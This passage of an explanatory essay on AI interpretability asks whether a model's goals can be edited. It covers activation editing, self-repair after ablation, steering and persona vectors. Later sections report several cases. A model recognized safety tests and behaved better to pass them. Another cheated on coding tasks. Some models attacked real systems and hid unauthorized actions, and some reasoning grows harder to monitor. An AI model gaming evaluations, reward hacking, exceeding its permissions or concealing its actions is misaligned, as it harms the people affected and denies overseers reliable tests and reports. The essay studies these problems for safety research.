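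In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit is evidence that a behavior is localized where the edit was made. They used a model with 1,024 attention heads and questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. Adding the average difference in activations between truthful and false answers made the model more truthful, and it worked much better at these heads than at 16 random ones.

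A further test by Wang and Veitch weakened this apparently strong evidence that truthfulness was localized in the 16 heads. They used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, changing the 16 heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the model's attention layers, but changing random sets of 16 often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective on their own, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

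Training an edit can put information into a head that never carried it, as with the brightness channel. In this method, the strength of the edit also depended on the activations of every head in the layer, even when the method edited only one. The results therefore show that edits in many places can control truthfulness, but not whether some heads represent it better than others. The simpler edits, which took their content from the model's own activations, did work better on the 16 heads. Wang and Veitch caution that this could be because the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the quality of the edits.

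Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location does matter if an edit has to last. They distinguish the layers where a model looks up a fact from the later parts that turn the fact into an answer. Causal tracing tends to pick out the later parts because they have a large direct effect on the output. To find the lookup stage for facts about athletes, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

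They then retrained selected parts of three open models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions about these athletes, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than models edited with the other methods, by a margin of more than 40%. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited according to causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers. This may be because the early layers of the models edited according to causal tracing still represented the original sport almost perfectly, as measured by probes.

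The advantage was small when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of a whole group of athletes, for example from basketball to golf, and the relearning test was informative for only one of their tasks. Still, the results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. An edit almost anywhere can change what a model answers, but editing the source makes the old answer harder to bring back.

An edit to a goal could fail in the same way. The system might pursue the new goal on the tasks the engineer tried while the old goal remained in earlier layers, where any part of the network that the edit missed could still use it. Early signs would be that a probe can still detect the old goal in the layers before the edit, or that the old goal returns when someone rewords the task or after a small amount of unrelated training.

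### When other parts compensate

An engineer might prefer to delete a harmful goal without replacing it. In the eleven-channel model, deleting one channel fails to remove the goal because of redundancy, as the other ten keep working exactly as before. Real networks can also compensate, with the remaining parts changing what they do once a part is gone.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers one at a time from a language model with 7 billion weights while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less after the removal. Developers sometimes switch off random parts of a network during training, which would favor the development of backups, but this model was not trained that way.

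A year later, Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes while the models processed ordinary text. The rest of the model often compensated for the missing head, but usually only partly. The amount of compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Some of this compensation came from normalization, in which a network rescales its activations to a standard size before using them. Suppose the eleven-channel network divides its activations by their length, the square root of the sum of their squares. With all eleven channels, A's total is 11/√11, or 3.32. With one channel missing, it is 10/√10, or 3.16. The total falls by only 5%, although the experimenter removed 9% of the signal.

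Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists self-repair among the obstacles to fully reverse-engineering networks, because it makes the results of causal interventions hard to interpret. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording activations in the rest of the network before and after deleting a part. If the behaviour survives and the other activations stay the same, the network already had copies of what was deleted. If the other activations change in ways that restore the behaviour, the network has compensated, which is an early sign that the goal will survive the deletion. Removing several parts at once is a stronger test, but it can damage the network in general, so researchers should compare the results with those from removing the same number of random parts.

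### Changing many drives

If a network contains a heuristic bundle, editing one drive leaves the others unchanged and active in their own contexts. The engineer can look for the drives and edit them one by one, or retrain the whole network on a wide range of situations. Either method succeeds only if none of the old drives still controls behaviour in any context. This is hard to establish because nobody has a complete list of the contexts that affect a large model's behaviour. When the change fails, the model typically behaves well in the contexts someone has checked but behaves as before in others.

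A little evidence suggests that separate edits help when the targets are in different places. Guo and colleagues changed 64 assorted facts in four batches of 16, choosing the layers for each batch separately. The new answers carried over to multiple-choice questions slightly better than when the researchers edited many facts together.

An early sign of a bundle is that the same edit has very different effects on different inputs. Averages can hide this. If a steering vector has an effect of 2 units in the intended direction on 70 of 100 inputs and 1 unit in the opposite direction on the other 30, the average effect is 1.1 units in the intended direction. Someone who saw only the average would probably call the vector a success.

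Steering vectors have inconsistent effects on real models. In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured the effects of steering vectors for many behaviours on individual inputs. For some behaviours, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on close to half the inputs. Part of the variation came from superficial features of the test, such as which answer option stood for the behaviour. Braun and colleagues reported similar variation in 2025. They built vectors from pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without, and found that steering worked better when the difference in activations between the two examples pointed in a similar direction across pairs.

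Before editing a model, engineers could compute a separate vector for each kind of situation, such as conversation, programming and long tasks with tools, and compare their directions. If the vectors point in nearly the same direction, a single edit has a reasonable chance of working across situations. If the directions differ, an edit based on the vectors' average may not work well in any of the situations. Different directions don't prove that there is a bundle, because the examples used to compute the vectors may also differ in irrelevant ways, such as wording.

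Broad retraining does not require finding each drive, but the new behaviour may appear only in situations like those in the training data. For example, safety training made the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks behave well in conversation, but not as a coding agent. The engineer therefore has to test the model in kinds of situations that were missing from the retraining, not just on new examples of familiar ones.

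### Steering after training and during it

Work on persona vectors, which Anthropic published in August 2025, compares two ways of using a direction to change a model's conduct. The researchers extract a vector for a character trait in four steps:

1. They give a language model the name of a trait, such as sycophancy, and a short description. It writes pairs of opposing instructions, one calling for the trait and one for its opposite, along with questions that are likely to bring the trait out.
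2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Another model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the researchers keep only the answers that match their instructions.
4. In each layer, they average the activations over the words of the answers with the trait, do the same for the answers without it, and subtract. They then choose the layer whose vector steers the model best.

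They applied the method to two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights, focusing mainly on malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. Fine-tuning on data that encouraged these traits, or on data with mistakes in subjects such as medicine and mathematics, moved the models' activations along the vectors. The further the activations moved, the more strongly a model usually showed the trait.

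One remedy is to subtract the vector after training, every time the model produces a word. This weakened the traits, but subtracting a large multiple of the vector also lowered the models' scores on a broad test of academic knowledge. The other is to add the vector during fine-tuning, which pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, and to stop adding it afterwards. The traits then grew much less, and the models kept more of their general ability.

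Pushing a model towards malice during training makes it less malicious afterwards. Suppose the training data favour a value of 5 along the trait's direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 5. If researchers add the 5 themselves during fine-tuning, there is no pressure on the weights to produce it, and the value returns to 0 when they stop adding it. Subtracting 5 after ordinary fine-tuning instead lowers the value by the same amount on every input. If fine-tuning raised the value to only 1 for a question about chemistry, subtraction leaves it at −4, which the model may rarely have encountered. This could be why steering after training damages general ability more than steering during training.

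Steering during training can work even if a trait depends on more than one variable, because it only has to block the change that training would otherwise make. It would fail if training produced the same trait in another way. An early sign of this would be the trait getting stronger in situations unlike the questions that the researchers used to extract the vector. No one has shown that the method would work for goals. Persona vectors, like the directions behind emergent misalignment, describe how a model tends to act, not an outcome that it pursues by whatever means are available.

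The researchers could also use the vectors to predict which data would strengthen the trait before they trained a model on it. They did this by measuring how strongly the training examples pointed along a vector.

### Working through behaviour alone

If goals exist only in behaviour, a model has no internal goal to overwrite. Engineers can change the training data and rewards, then test what the model does. The change would succeed if the model behaved as intended across a wide range of tests, including some designed by people who have not seen the training data. One change that worked was moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels.

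This approach fails when a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. Google DeepMind describes such a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic researchers made a steering vector from two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the part that represented being in a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

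The 8% is also uncertain. Google DeepMind points out that steering can have side effects, so it is hard to verify that such a change comes from a model no longer recognizing the test. Adding random vectors of the same size would show how much misbehaviour comes from disturbance alone. But the original 0% was not a reliable estimate of how the model would behave in real use.

Testers can see some early signs of this failure without examining the model's internals. A score may improve suddenly although nothing in the training explains it. The model may also write that it suspects it is being tested, though a model could recognize a test without mentioning it. Testers can also make a scenario more and more realistic and see whether the model's behavior changes, but this could miss a model that recognizes even the most realistic scenario as a test.

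Someone who believes that goals exist only in behaviour could still use the steering vector, because it changed how the model represented its situation, and their view is only about goals, so they don't have to refuse to look inside a model.

| If the goal is | What to change | Success | How it fails | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single goal variable | That variable, as close to its source as possible | The system pursues the new goal in new situations with its old skill | The old goal survives upstream or in other copies | Probes still read the old goal, or it returns after a little retraining |
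| A heuristic bundle | Many drives separately, or the whole network through broad retraining | No old drive controls behaviour in any context | Old drives persist in contexts nobody checked | The same edit helps on some inputs and backfires on others |
| Behaviour only | Training data and rewards | The system behaves as intended in varied tests by independent testers | Behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use | Scores improve for no clear reason, or change as tests become more realistic |

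Mistaking a bundle for a single variable is the more serious error, because engineers may release a model whose old drives are still active in contexts they never checked. Mistaking a single variable for a bundle only leads to unnecessary editing and testing. So it makes sense to test an edit in many contexts even when the evidence favours a single variable.

### How two laboratories changed their priorities

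In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now chooses problems that could affect whether very advanced AI turns out well, and measures progress on practical tasks. One such task is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning.

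The team said it was disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own, and that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. It also said models had begun to behave in ways worth studying directly, such as recognizing when they are being tested. But the team considers its strongest argument for the new approach to be that it seems to have more effect.

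Most of these reasons don't help decide whether a goal is a single variable or a bundle. Self-repair is more relevant because it weakens the evidence from failed ablations, but it doesn't favour either structure. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 shows that engineers can usefully change a model's behaviour with a very incomplete understanding of how it works. That success reveals little about where the model represents that it is being tested or how widely it spreads this information, as the eleven channels show.

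In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders worked well for the team when it wanted to find unexpected explanations, but that steering vectors and linear probes did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. An engineer can build a steering vector for a goal only after working out what the goal might be, because the method needs examples with and without that goal. Changing an unknown goal therefore requires different tools for identifying the goal and for changing it.

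Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still studies how models think and generalize.

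One reason not to rely on behaviour alone when checking whether a goal has changed is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This concern applies whether a model has one goal variable or many drives, since either could influence decisions without appearing in the text.

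Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved, including by directing cyber exploits at real people and systems and trying to cover up actions that were not allowed. Lindsey says that investigations of such incidents often depend on finding out what a model was thinking or which parts of its situation drove its decisions. The findings could also be evidence about how models store goals. If suppressing one internal representation prevented both the exploits and the cover-ups, that would suggest a shared cause, which might be a goal. If each kind of misconduct needed its own edit, separate drives would be more likely.
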